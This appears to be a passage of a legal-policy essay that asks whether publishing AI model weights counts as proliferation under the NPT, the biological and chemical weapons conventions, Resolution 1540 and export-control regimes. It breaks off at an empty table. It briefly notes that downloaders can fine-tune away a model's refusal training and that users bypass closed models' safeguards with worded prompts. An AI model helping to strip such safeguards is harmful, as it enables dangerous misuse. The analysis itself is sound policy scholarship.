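# Open release of AI model weights and the legal meaning of proliferation

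## Model weights, open release and nonproliferation law

Open-weight release means publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download them and run the model. Nonproliferation law consists of the treaties, Security Council decisions and export rules that states use to try to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. Writers on AI policy often speak of the "proliferation" of open models, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) does, and the word implies that publishing weights is something like passing a weapon to a new owner. Whether the law supports that comparison depends on what the law forbids and on what a person has after downloading the weights.

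### What weights are and what a downloader can do with them

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of arithmetic operations. The weights are the numbers in those operations. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts them over trillions of fragments of text, called tokens, until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in its 2024 report on open-weight models that performance also depends on other factors, including the model's architecture and the type of data. But training is the expensive step, and the weights hold its result. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and whoever has the weights can avoid most of that cost.

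The weights are a large file. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion of them, which fill 810 gigabytes of memory at their original two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes at one byte each. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running the model on one's own hardware takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before servers and electricity. The paper therefore distinguishes release from access, since everyone may download such a model but far fewer people can use it without renting someone else's machines. The gap narrows quickly as models get smaller. The paper mentions an 8-billion-parameter model, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek through distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one), that runs on a personal computer.

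Anyone who downloads a model's weights and has enough hardware can run the model without the developer knowing, and can also change it. Fine-tuning trains the model a little further on new examples, quantization rounds the weights so that they fit on a smaller machine, and merging combines several models into one. NTIA found that such techniques need much less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. A hospital can use them to adapt a model while keeping patient records on its own computers, but they also allow someone to remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and then give the altered copy away.

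Someone who downloads a model's weights usually does not get the training data or training code, which is why both Bengio and colleagues and Özcan and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for most of these releases. The downloader has a working copy of the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch without the data and code. This distinction matters because nonproliferation rules often treat a weapon and the means of producing it separately.

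### Interfaces, vetted sharing and theft

Open release is one of several ways people outside a company come to use its model. These ways differ in who holds a copy and how much control the developer keeps.

| Route | Who holds a working copy | Who picks the recipients | Can the developer stop a user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | The developer | The developer, account by account | Yes |
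| Vetted sharing | The developer and the chosen recipients | The developer | By contract, as long as recipients comply |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads | Nobody | No, apart from licence terms that are hard to enforce |
| Theft | The developer and the thief | The thief | No |

When a developer offers a model through an interface, the weights stay on servers the developer controls. The user sends and receives text through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model this way. NTIA noted that users bypass closed models' safeguards with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning through the API. But Solaiman and colleagues observe that the operator of an API can identify users, limit their requests and block them at any time. Blocked users keep only the answers they have already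 collected.

In vetted sharing, the developer gives the weights to recipients it has chosen, such as academic researchers who have signed an agreement. A developer can also stage a release, starting with a small group and widening it as problems come to light. Technically, a vetted recipient can do everything with the weights that a public downloader can. The developer knows who the recipients are and has their promises, but promises sometimes fail. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had offered to approved researchers, leaked online.

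An open-weight release has no list of recipients. Many developers attach a licence, but it restricts use only if users comply voluntarily or a court enforces it. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence terms prohibit. Some developers also release weights in ways that make them impractical to remove from the internet. The French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central host that could take the file down.

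Someone who steals model weights gets the same kind of file as someone who downloads them, but possibly a more capable model, since the best closed models are on average ahead of the open ones. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to keep out the best-resourced attackers. An important legal difference between theft and publication is that the developer does not intend the theft. A rule requiring developers to guard their weights would clearly apply to a company that was robbed, but a rule against giving weights away might not.

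### The instruments of nonproliferation law

The oldest and best known of them is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* counts 190 parties, or 191 with North Korea, whose status is in dispute. Under the treaty, nuclear-weapon states are those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Roughly, the first group promises not to pass weapons on or help others get them, and the second promises not to take or make them and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and commit to negotiating towards disarmament.

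The other two treaties make no such division between states that may have the weapons and states that may not. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*, parties may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, retain or transfer biological weapons, and must destroy or convert any they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, sets much the same rules for chemical weapons. It also has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, while the Biological Weapons Convention has none.

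All three treaties bind only the states that joined them, but the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) binds every UN member because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The resolution targets non-state actors such as terrorist groups, smugglers and private suppliers. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst) calls it "legislative" because it laid down general rules in an area where states usually make law by agreement. States must not support non-state actors who seek these weapons. They must outlaw such attempts at home and maintain controls, including export controls, over the weapons and what the resolution calls "related materials".

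The supplier arrangements are looser. These are four groups of exporting states that agree on lists of sensitive goods and technology:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, covers nuclear material, equipment and technology.
- The Australia Group, in the gloss that Mutimer (2000), in *The Weapons State*, gives it, controls technology related to chemical and biological weapons.
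- The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones, with their components.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use items, meaning those with both civil and military uses. Its lists already include some computers and software.

None of the four regimes is a treaty. Each member implements the lists through its own export-control law, so a company normally encounters them as a licence requirement from its own government. Wassenaar's main concern is conventional weapons, whereas most uses of the word "proliferation" in the other instruments refer to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

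### The missing definition

Specialists commonly distinguish horizontal proliferation, the spread of weapons to new holders, from vertical proliferation, the growth or improvement of an existing arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Nuclear Nonproliferation* draws the same distinction, though it describes vertical proliferation only as improvement in quality. In *The Other Proliferation* (Project Syndicate, 2024), Richard Haass argues that the upgrading of arsenals by China, Russia and the United States may now be the greater danger. Calling open release proliferation is a claim about the horizontal kind, because it concerns who gains possession of something. A nuclear power that used a downloaded model to design better warheads would raise a problem of vertical proliferation, but it could do the same with a model of its own that it never published.

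The treaties do not define "proliferation". In the text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* reproduced by UNODA, the word appears only in the title and in one line of the preamble, where the parties state their belief that proliferation would make nuclear war more likely. The only term the treaty defines is "nuclear-weapon State". The next line of the preamble refers to preventing the "wider dissemination" of nuclear weapons, which suggests the horizontal sense of proliferation. Article VI, which contains the duties concerning existing arsenals, refers instead to the arms race and disarmament. The Biological Weapons Convention has no article of definitions, and the long one in the Chemical Weapons Convention does not contain the word.

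In Resolution 1540, the Council used "proliferation" throughout but did not define it, although a footnote defines three other terms. The Council's usage gives mixed evidence about whether the word covers more than weapons and their means of delivery. The first line refers to proliferation "of" these, with no mention of ingredients or know-how. Paragraph 3 requires controls over related materials to prevent proliferation, and controls on financing and transport that "would contribute to proliferation", so a shipment that contributes to proliferation is presumably something short of it. But the preamble also says that illicit trafficking in weapons and related materials adds "a new dimension to the issue of proliferation", which sounds as if trafficking in materials were itself part of proliferation.

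The Nuclear Threat Initiative's glossary defines nonproliferation as measures to prevent the spread of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and their delivery systems. This is decent evidence of the term's ordinary meaning, which lawyers consider when interpreting a treaty, but a glossary creates no obligations. Political scientists do not agree on one threshold for nuclear proliferation. Those who count cases have to decide whether to include a state when it explores, pursues or acquires a nuclear weapon.

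The legal meaning therefore has to come from the acts that the instruments forbid. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, a chapter of an online course on nonproliferation, explains that the treaty's first three articles set out its principles of non-proliferation. A state breaches the NPT by doing something those articles prohibit, and the word "non-proliferation" in the title adds no further prohibition. India's 1998 nuclear tests were clearly proliferation in the ordinary sense, and the United States imposed sanctions under its own law. But India had never joined the NPT, so it broke no duty under that treaty.

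### The claim in four premises

Taken as a statement of law, "open release is proliferation" needs four things to be true:

1. **The weights are a covered object.** They must count as a weapon, or as material, equipment or technology that the rule in question reaches.
2. **Publication is a forbidden act.** Putting a file on the internet must amount to a transfer, an export, a form of assistance or whatever else the rule prohibits.
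3. **The public is a forbidden recipient.** The rule must exclude the people who can download the file, or at least some of them.
4. **The releaser, or its state, is bound.** Either the rule applies to the developer directly, or it obliges the developer's government to stop the release.

If one of the five nuclear-weapon states handed a finished warhead to a neighbour, the case would easily satisfy all of these conditions. The NPT covers warheads, handing one over is a transfer, the treaty bars transfers to any recipient, and the state is a party.

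All four premises have to hold under the same instrument. Taking the object from an export-control list, the act from the NPT and the recipient from resolution 1540 would produce a prohibition that no state has agreed to. The premise that is hardest to establish also differs between instruments. A government can put almost any technology on its national export list, so the first premise depends on how the list is drafted, whereas under the NPT it depends on whether something is a nuclear explosive device or assistance in making one.

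The releaser is usually a company, which complicates the fourth premise. The treaties and resolution 1540 place their duties on states, and those duties bind a private developer only through the law of its own country. A release could therefore break no domestic law but still leave the developer's government in breach for having failed to legislate. A developer could also violate a national export rule that goes further than any international obligation requires, without putting its government in breach.

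## Transfer, possession and control in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT bans the spread of nuclear weapons in two short articles, one for states that have them and one for states that do not. Both articles bind only governments and cover only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices, not model weights. Anyone who calls open release proliferation in the NPT's sense is therefore arguing by analogy that the treaty would ban publishing weights if it covered them. Whether it would depends on what "transfer", "possession" and "control" mean, and governments have disagreed about that since before they signed the treaty.

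### Articles I and II, clause by clause

Article I contains the promises of the nuclear-weapon states. In the text UNODA reproduces, a semicolon separates the ban on transfer from the ban on assistance.

A nuclear-weapon state would most clearly breach the treaty by transferring a warhead, whether as a gift, a sale or a loan. But the treaty does not define "transfer", and it leaves open whether moving a warhead into another country counts as one if the state's own soldiers stay with it.

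Article I also bans the transfer of control over weapons. Because the drafters listed control separately, a state could violate the article without moving a weapon, for example by giving an ally the codes to a warhead that stays in its original bunker. The word "possession" never appears in the treaty, although nearly all explanations of the treaty use it. For the receiving side, the treaty uses the verbs "receive", "manufacture" and "acquire".

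The ban covers transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", which on its face includes a close ally, a company, a terrorist group or another nuclear-weapon state. The legal scholar Anna Hood (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* that Sri Lanka was still worried about the last of these in 1985. It wanted the final document of that year's five-yearly review conference to confirm that Article I rules out transfers between nuclear-weapon states.

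The treaty also bars a state from making the transfer "indirectly". The Soviet draft of September 1965 explained this word as referring to transfers "through third states or groups of states", but the final text dropped the explanation. A state clearly makes an indirect transfer if it gives a warhead to a friendly government on the understanding that the government will pass it on. It is less clear whether a transfer is indirect when the item reaches a further holder against the supplier's wishes, as happened when Meta's LLaMA weights leaked.

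The ban on assistance covers more kinds of conduct than the ban on transfer, including helping "in any way", encouraging and inducing, but it applies only when a non-nuclear-weapon state is making or acquiring the weapon. Neither ban covers American help with British warheads, so long as the United States does not transfer a weapon or control over one.

Article I's promise not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make a bomb, and the matching promise in Article II not to seek or receive such help, are the only parts of either article that could apply to model weights without an analogy. If the US government gave a non-nuclear-weapon state a model to help it design a warhead, the model would be a means of assistance, as blueprints or a visiting engineer would be. The breach would be the help with the bomb, so it would be the same if the government kept the weights and sent only the model's answers.

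The assistance clause in Article I probably does not cover a general open release that happens to help a weapons programme, although the words "in any way" leave some room for that reading. The clause also prohibits encouraging and inducing, which are normally directed at a particular party for a particular end, and this suggests that assisting should be read the same way. The wide reading is also hard to reconcile with Article IV, in which the parties agree to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of scientific and technological information for peaceful nuclear uses. Much of that information could be useful to a bomb-maker, so if every publication that a weapons programme found useful were assistance, the parties would breach Article I by doing what they promised in Article IV. Article IV does make the right to peaceful nuclear energy subject to Articles I and II, so a peaceful label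 would not excuse deliberate help. The biological and chemical weapons conventions have their own assistance clauses, which are worded differently.

Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive a transfer of nuclear weapons or of control over them, not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or receive help in making them. They do not promise to refrain from helping others. Article III restricts exports by all parties, but only of nuclear material and of equipment designed to process it, and it allows these exports once inspections apply.

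This imbalance produces odd results if weights take the place of weapons. Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral are all based in nuclear-weapon states, so their governments would have a duty not to transfer weights. A developer in Canada or South Korea would be in a state that had promised not to make or acquire such a model, but had made no promise about giving one away.

### The dispute over nuclear sharing

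The hardest case for these terms has been nuclear sharing, in which one state bases its nuclear weapons in another and prepares the host's forces to use them. The United States has done this with NATO allies in some form since 1954. According to Hood, it keeps weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey under American custody and trains allied personnel to handle them, and NATO policy would allow those personnel to deploy and use them in a war. Every NATO member except France takes part in the Nuclear Planning Group, which develops the alliance's nuclear policy. Russia started a similar arrangement with Belarus in 2023.

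Hood applies the standard rules of treaty interpretation, which give words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. She finds two dictionary definitions of "transfer" that lead to opposite results. The first is to convey something from one person, place or situation to another. By that definition, flying a bomb from the United States to a base in Germany is a transfer, and letting German personnel handle it in training may be one too. The second is to give someone else possession or control of something. By that definition, basing the bomb in Germany is lawful as long as the Americans keep possession and control of it, and the legality of training depends on how much possession or control the trainees get.

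Hood considers two ways of breaking the tie and thinks neither works. One is to appeal to the treaty's purpose, since it would be strange for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to let them move to new countries. The sharing states answer that weapons have not proliferated until ownership or control is transferred, so the argument depends on having already decided what proliferation is. The other is to point out that Article I lists transfer of weapons and transfer of control separately, which might suggest that a weapon can be transferred without its control. Hood replies that the drafters may have listed both to cover transfers of a weapon together with its control as well as transfers of control alone.

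"Control" is also hard to interpret. It can mean exercising "restraining or directing influence" over something, or having power over it. An ally in the Nuclear Planning Group has some restraining influence because it can argue against a policy. But it is one of many members, and neither definition specifies whether a share of the power counts as control.

NATO states interpret "transfer" and "control" narrowly. In their view, a transfer occurs only when a weapon is physically in another state and control over it has also passed, and the treaty does not address planning or training. Many other parties reject all of this. They regard basing and training as transfers, and they argue that joint decisions give the allies some control in peacetime, which becomes complete if allied personnel use the weapons in wartime.

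The negotiating record does not settle what counts as proliferation, because states disagreed about what the treaty should ban. In March 1966 the British delegate offered what he called a common-sense definition, under which proliferation occurs when a non-nuclear-weapon state or group of states gets "its own independent capability to fire nuclear weapons" without a nuclear-weapon state's explicit and concurrent decision. The Soviet Union wanted a stricter rule that would keep other states out of the ownership, control and use of the weapons, though its proposals still allowed a nuclear-weapon state to base them abroad under its own command. Burma, India and other non-aligned states wanted to close every route to proliferation, and Poland argued for banning even a physical transfer that left ownership, possession and control unchanged.

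The full committee could not reconcile these positions, so the two superpowers negotiated Articles I and II between themselves. The United States gave up its plan for a jointly manned NATO nuclear force but wanted to keep its existing sharing arrangements. Hood argues that because the Soviet Union would not endorse those arrangements in writing, American officials drafted language ambiguous enough for both governments to accept. A June 1966 memorandum in the National Security Archive shows officials considering whether to include a more specific phrase on "physical access", but the treaty contains no such phrase.

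Historians and lawyers disagree about whether the ambiguity settled anything. Alberque (2017), a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, concludes that the two governments wrote the text together so that NATO's arrangements would be compatible with it. There is good evidence that the Americans saw it this way. Fisher and Meeker (1966), two senior US government lawyers, advised in *Revised Draft Language for a Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the draft would "not disturb existing bilateral relationships" for supplying allies with American weapons in a war. In April 1967 the United States also told the Soviet Union how it read the text. But in an American briefing paper from the previous month, also in the National Security Archive, the answer to whether the Soviets would read the treaty differently is "We can never be sure".

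Even if Alberque is right about what the two governments intended, Hood's objection stands. A treaty's negotiating history counts in its interpretation only if it shows an understanding that all the negotiating states shared. The United States explained its reading to its allies and perhaps to some "key delegations", but did not publish it until eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing about the US reading. India, however, complained in 1967 that the draft did not deal with basing or training, so some critics of sharing also thought the text permitted it.

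Later practice has not produced agreement. In 1975 the first review conference declared that all parties had faithfully observed Articles I and II, while both superpowers openly kept nuclear weapons in other countries. This is probably the best evidence for the permissive reading. But Yugoslavia recorded its dissatisfaction with the document, and other states raised objections at later conferences. Russia called NATO's arrangements a blatant violation in 2015 and repeated the charge in 2022. In 2023 President Putin announced that Russia would do the same in Belarus "without violating our obligations". China told the 2022 conference that sharing "is itself nuclear proliferation".

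The argument continued at the 2026 review conference, where the NATO official Boris Ruge argued that sharing was older than the treaty, that the negotiators had known about it and that it had always been consistent with the treaty, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO defends nuclear deterrence as arms control hopes face 'grave challenges'*. Guo (2026), in *Enhanced NATO nuclear sharing will lead to higher proliferation risks*, a column for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, accuses NATO of proliferation. The column cites new host countries, more precise bombs and better aircraft as evidence, which mixes the horizontal and vertical senses of the word. The conference ended on 22 May without an outcome document, the third in a row to do so, as the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports, so it produced no agreed interpretation that could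 end the dispute.

Hood considers only one of the disputed practices clearly settled. She argues that a nuclear-weapon state would break Article I if it gave allied forces control of its weapons during a war. The United States has argued that the treaty would no longer apply once a war began, so it could then hand weapons to its allies. Hood rejects this because the treaty has no provision for lapsing in wartime, and Article X instead lets a party whose supreme interests are in danger withdraw on three months' notice. In 1985 the parties also agreed on the aim of preventing further proliferation "under any circumstances". Hood concludes that Articles I and II do not settle whether basing, training and joint planning are allowed, and she advises opponents of sharing to rely on the disarmament duty in Article VI instead.

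Governments have argued for nearly sixty years about allies that have a weapon nearby without the power to use it, or some say over a weapon they do not have. Open release of model weights is closer to the settled case, because someone who downloads a model has a working copy and can use it without asking anyone. If weights were weapons, and the downloader were a non-nuclear-weapon state, the download would meet even the British definition of 1966, the most permissive one proposed. The ambiguity that Hood describes therefore does little to support open release. It matters more for arrangements in which the developer keeps some control.

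### Five ways of sharing a model

The table below compares a developer to a nuclear-weapon state and a foreign user to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The columns on movement, possession and control treat the weights as the weapon. The column on assistance applies Article I as written and shows whether the developer is helping someone build a nuclear weapon, assuming the model is capable enough to help.

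| Case | Do the weights move? | Who possesses a working copy? | Who controls the foreign use? | Does the developer assist a bomb programme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface | No | The developer | The user, within limits that the developer can change at any time | Possibly, one answer at a time |
| Weights hosted abroad under the developer's keys | Yes | The developer, as long as the keys stay secret | The developer | No, because the host cannot run the model |
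| A copy sold to one foreign buyer | Yes | The developer and the buyer | The buyer, apart from any contract terms | Yes, if the buyer has such a programme and the developer knows it |
| Theft | Yes | The developer and the thief | The thief | No, unless the developer let it happen |
| Open release | Yes, with each download | The developer and everyone who downloads | Each downloader | Doubtful, because the developer need not have any programme in mind |

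The sale is clearly a transfer under both of Hood's definitions, because the file moves, the buyer can run it, and the developer meant this to happen. It would still be a transfer if the buyer were in another nuclear-weapon state.

Weights hosted abroad are the closest match to American nuclear bombs in Europe. Suppose that a US company stores an encrypted model in a German data centre and alone holds the keys. This is a transfer if conveying a thing to another place is enough, but not if a transfer requires a change of possession or control. The arrangement differs from a sale only as long as the keys keep the data centre's operator from using the weights. The Soviet Union objected to allied soldiers having any access to the bombs, because a guard who can touch a bomb has a better chance of taking it. The operator likewise has a better chance of taking the weights than an ordinary thief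 does, particularly if the model runs on its machines and the weights have to be readable there while it does.

Access through an interface is a difficult case for anyone who relies on the word "control". Nothing moves and the user possesses nothing, but the user directs the model towards a task of their own choosing, and ordinarily no employee of the developer decides on each request. An ally that could fire an American missile at will, until the Americans noticed and locked it out, would have control of that missile in any sense that mattered. The developer's power to block the account is a stronger safeguard than this comparison suggests, because most harmful projects take many requests, while a warhead needs to go off only once. But if "control" covered any directing influence, every chatbot subscription would be a transfer of control. Singling out open release therefore requires a narrower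 reading, in which control means being able to use something without the developer's continuing cooperation.

If the treaty's rules applied to AI models, a model could spread by theft without a breach of Article I, because its developer would have transferred nothing. The thief would gain everything a buyer gains, and if the thief were working for a non-nuclear-weapon state, that state would have "otherwise acquired" the model, contrary to Article II. Neither article requires a state to guard its weapons well. A report that a new party has obtained a model therefore does not show that the previous holder did anything the treaty would forbid.

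Open release has all the physical features of the sale, but nobody chose the recipient. In both cases the developer still has the model afterwards, whereas a seller cannot keep a warhead it has handed over.

### Giving a copy and keeping one

One could argue that a developer that publishes a model has shared or multiplied it without transferring it, because the developer still has the model. A state that hands over a warhead, by contrast, no longer has that warhead.

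Hood's definition of transfer as making over possession or control gives some support to the idea that you have not transferred something if you still have it. Someone who makes over a house to their daughter no longer owns it. NATO's defence of nuclear sharing also seems to rest on this idea, since its main point is that the bombs never leave American custody and control. The structure of Article I fits too, because it bans assistance separately from transfer. If a nuclear-weapon state copies its warhead designs for an ally, it still has the originals, but the ban on assistance covers what it did. The ban on transfer could then cover only objects that leave one owner for another, without opening a gap in the treaty.

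These arguments are weaker than they look. NATO relies on American custody of the same bombs that are in Germany, whereas a developer that has released a model keeps custody only of its own copy and has no control over anyone else's. The right comparison is with the United States giving Germany one bomb and keeping the rest of its arsenal. Nobody would defend that transfer on the ground that the United States still had its other bombs.

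The comparison with copied designs fails for a different reason. A state that copies a warhead design must still build the bomb, but someone who downloads weights already has the finished model. The training code and data are the equivalent of a warhead design, and most open releases leave them out.

Hood's other definition, conveying, does not require the giver to lose anything, since people convey news and warnings and still have them. In her survey of the review conferences, diplomats also used "transfer" for things that can only be copied, such as know-how, which a country keeps when it passes it on. Germany assured the 1995 conference that it had never received any transfer of "nuclear material or know how for military purposes". In 1980 Morocco said the "transfer of nuclear technology and equipment" was difficult to reconcile with Article I. A delegate's choice of noun in a speech does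 not bind 190 states, but these speeches are decent evidence of what the word ordinarily means in this setting.

The treaty's purpose is the best argument against reading "transfer" to require that the giver lose the item. Article II bans both receiving and manufacturing nuclear weapons. Either one gives a state a weapon it did not have before, even though manufacture takes no weapon from anyone else. If warheads could be copied like files, the drafters would hardly have let a government hand out copies because it had kept the original. Loss matters to inspectors who keep accounts of nuclear material, but the word "transfer" does not have to imply it.

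### Transfer without a chosen recipient

The other, more serious difficulty is that a transfer requires a recipient. Article II refers to receiving a transfer from a transferor, so the drafters evidently pictured two parties and a handover. The phrase "any recipient whatsoever" broadens who can be the recipient but still requires one. On this view, a developer who uploads a model has made it available but has not yet transferred it. If nobody downloads the file, nobody has received anything, and Article I does not separately ban offering a weapon or making one available.

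This is a fair reading of the grammar, but it doesn't fit how downloads work. A server sends a complete copy of the file to the particular machine that requested it. The recipient is therefore as definite as the buyer in a private sale, even if the developer has not tried to find out who it is. Not knowing should not help the developer much under a clause that makes the recipient's identity irrelevant.

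If a nuclear-weapon state left a dozen warheads in an unlocked shed, published the address and invited people to take them, it would be a weak defence to say that it had no particular recipient in mind. Open release of model weights is similar, because a developer publishes weights so that people will download them. That invitation distinguishes open release from theft through poor security, where the developer has arguably transferred nothing.

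The same reasoning applies when someone other than the developer sends the file. Many developers put their weights on someone else's platform, and with BitTorrent, which Mistral used for Mixtral 8x7B, people who have already downloaded parts of the file pass them on to others. Those copies reach recipients through intermediaries the developer intended to use, which is what "indirectly" most naturally covers. A later copy that one user alters and gives to a friend is further from the developer's act. No one has had to decide how many steps "indirectly" can span for warheads, because a warhead can be in only one place at a time.

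On balance, the argument that one can transfer to everyone seems the better one, although the transfer takes place at download rather than upload. Uploading the file is a standing offer, which somebody accepts by downloading it. For a popular model, the delay is perhaps a few minutes. The number of transfers depends on the public's interest as well as the developer's decision, unlike in a sale to one buyer.

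The assistance clause is harder to apply to open release. It concerns help to a non-nuclear-weapon state, and most people who download a model are not acting for one, though some may be. A developer who publishes a general-purpose model does the same thing for a ministry's weapons laboratory as for a student writing an essay. Calling this assistance to the laboratory requires the very wide reading of "in any way" that is hard to reconcile with Article IV. But if a government released a model because it expected a certain ally to use it for a bomb, it would be assisting that ally even though the release was public.

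The ban on transferring nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever" makes sense because almost every state has promised in Article II not to have them, and the list of five exceptions is closed to new holders. No treaty sets out such a list for AI models. When a bank in Brazil downloads Llama, no promise of Brazil's is broken, and with enough money the bank could train a comparable model itself. If the analogy covered all of Articles I and II, it would forbid Brazil to do that, since Article II bans manufacture as well as receipt. If it covered only the ban on transfer, an American developer could not give the bank a model that the bank was free to build.

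## Whether model weights are weapons or related materials

Comparing a download to the handover of a warhead assumes that weights are weapons. Each legal instrument defines what it covers differently, and none mentions AI models. The NPT covers a type of object, the nuclear explosive device, whether it is meant for war or for digging a canal, and a file of weights is plainly not one. The biological and chemical weapons conventions are harder to apply because the same substance can count as a weapon or a medicine under them, depending on its purpose.

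### The general-purpose criterion

The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention used a general-purpose criterion, under which an agent or chemical counts as a weapon unless its type and quantity fit a permitted purpose. A fixed list of banned substances would have outlawed legitimate uses, such as disinfecting drinking water with chlorine or growing dangerous viruses to make vaccines, or it would have missed newly invented poisons.

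Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. Under this test, a cancer laboratory would be allowed to keep a few milligrams of a toxin, but not a drum of it in a barracks. The article also covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes".

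Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxic chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and has types and amounts consistent with it. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Munitions that release the chemicals also count, as does equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with the employment" of those munitions. The convention also lists chemicals in schedules, which determine what inspectors monitor. A new poison on no schedule is still a chemical weapon if someone makes it to kill people.

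A toxin becomes a biological weapon when someone holds it for a hostile purpose. That criterion applies to biological agents and chemicals, so a hostile purpose alone does not make a weapon of everything else a weapons programme might use, such as a microscope or an AI model. Model weights are not an agent, a toxin or a chemical, and developers rarely design them to disperse one. An exception might be a model trained to steer a particular drone so that it sprays nerve agent over a crowd, since those weights would arguably be part of the equipment that the chemical convention covers.

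The criterion would also work badly for model weights. An inspector who finds a tonne of a chemical where a gram would do can infer something about its intended use. The number of copies of a model someone holds doesn't allow that inference, because one copy serves a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory equally well.

The best textual support for including AI comes from the Biological Weapons Convention's 2006 review conference. The parties declared that Article I covers agents and their components "regardless of their origin and method of production", and that it applies to all developments in the life sciences and in "other fields of science relevant to the Convention". The BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reproduces the text. Machine learning is now clearly a relevant field. Still, the more natural reading is that new science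 cannot take a pathogen outside the ban. A toxin designed by a model is covered just as one from a castor bean is, and the model is part of the "method of production", which the parties treated as irrelevant to whether an agent is covered.

The parties could have updated this understanding at their 2022 conference, but CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) reports that the president dropped the article-by-article review for lack of consensus. Some writers want to change the definition itself. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a paper written for a biosecurity competition, argues that emerging technologies, including large language models, are outpacing the definition and creating an "accountability vacuum". It proposes expanding the convention to cover what it calls cyber-biothreats. This is weak evidence that people who worry about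 AI and biology consider the present text inadequate.

### Related materials and the lists behind them

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) covers means of delivery as well as weapons. A footnote defines means of delivery as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and are "specially designed" to do so. Earlier drafts covered systems intended for that use, according to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, who think the final wording will keep the definition from hampering legitimate trade in missiles and drones. A general-purpose AI model that could fly a drone would fall outside the definition, as would an ordinary drone.

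"Related materials" is a more promising category. The term means any material, equipment or technology "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements, or included on national control lists", provided that it "could be used for the design, development, production or use" of the weapons or their means of delivery. Weights would have to qualify as technology. Export-control officials usually treat software as a separate category and use "technology" to mean technical data or assistance needed to develop, make or use a product, as Brockmann and Héau (2025) explain in *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*. The footnote defining the term does not mention software, but it would be odd if the Council had meant to exclude it, and in ordinary English software is technology.

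The proviso about use is easy to satisfy, since even a spreadsheet could help design a bomb. The definition is narrower than that because a treaty, an arrangement or a national list must already cover the item. If a developer publishes a model that gives expert help with nerve agents, and no treaty, arrangement or list covers it, the weights are not related materials, however dangerous they are. If a government lists such models a month later, the same file becomes related material, at least for that government. The resolution therefore cannot be used to show that open release is proliferation unless a treaty, an arrangement or a national list already covers the model.

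It is unclear whether one government's list affects other governments. In *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a commentary for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Ahlström points out that the Council did not say which treaties and arrangements it had in mind or which national list counts. He thinks the definitions may raise more questions than they answer. During the negotiations, Pakistan objected that lists drawn up by closed groups such as the Australia Group "cannot automatically be accepted by or imposed upon states" outside those groups.

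Later practice tends to support Pakistan's position. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the committee that the Council set up to monitor the resolution neither endorses nor requires any control list, and each state may adopt the lists it considers appropriate. The resolution itself only "calls upon" states to develop such lists "when necessary", and Ahlström notes that only the paragraphs in which the Council "decides" something create obligations. So if the United States listed a class of models, the resolution would not require France or China to do the same. This is a serious weakness for open weights, because if even one country permits publication, anyone with an internet connection can get them.

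### Whom a state may not assist

Weights that are neither weapons nor related materials could still be a form of help. A state's duties not to assist differ in whom it may not help and with what.

| Instrument | Whom a state may not assist | In what |
|---|---|---|
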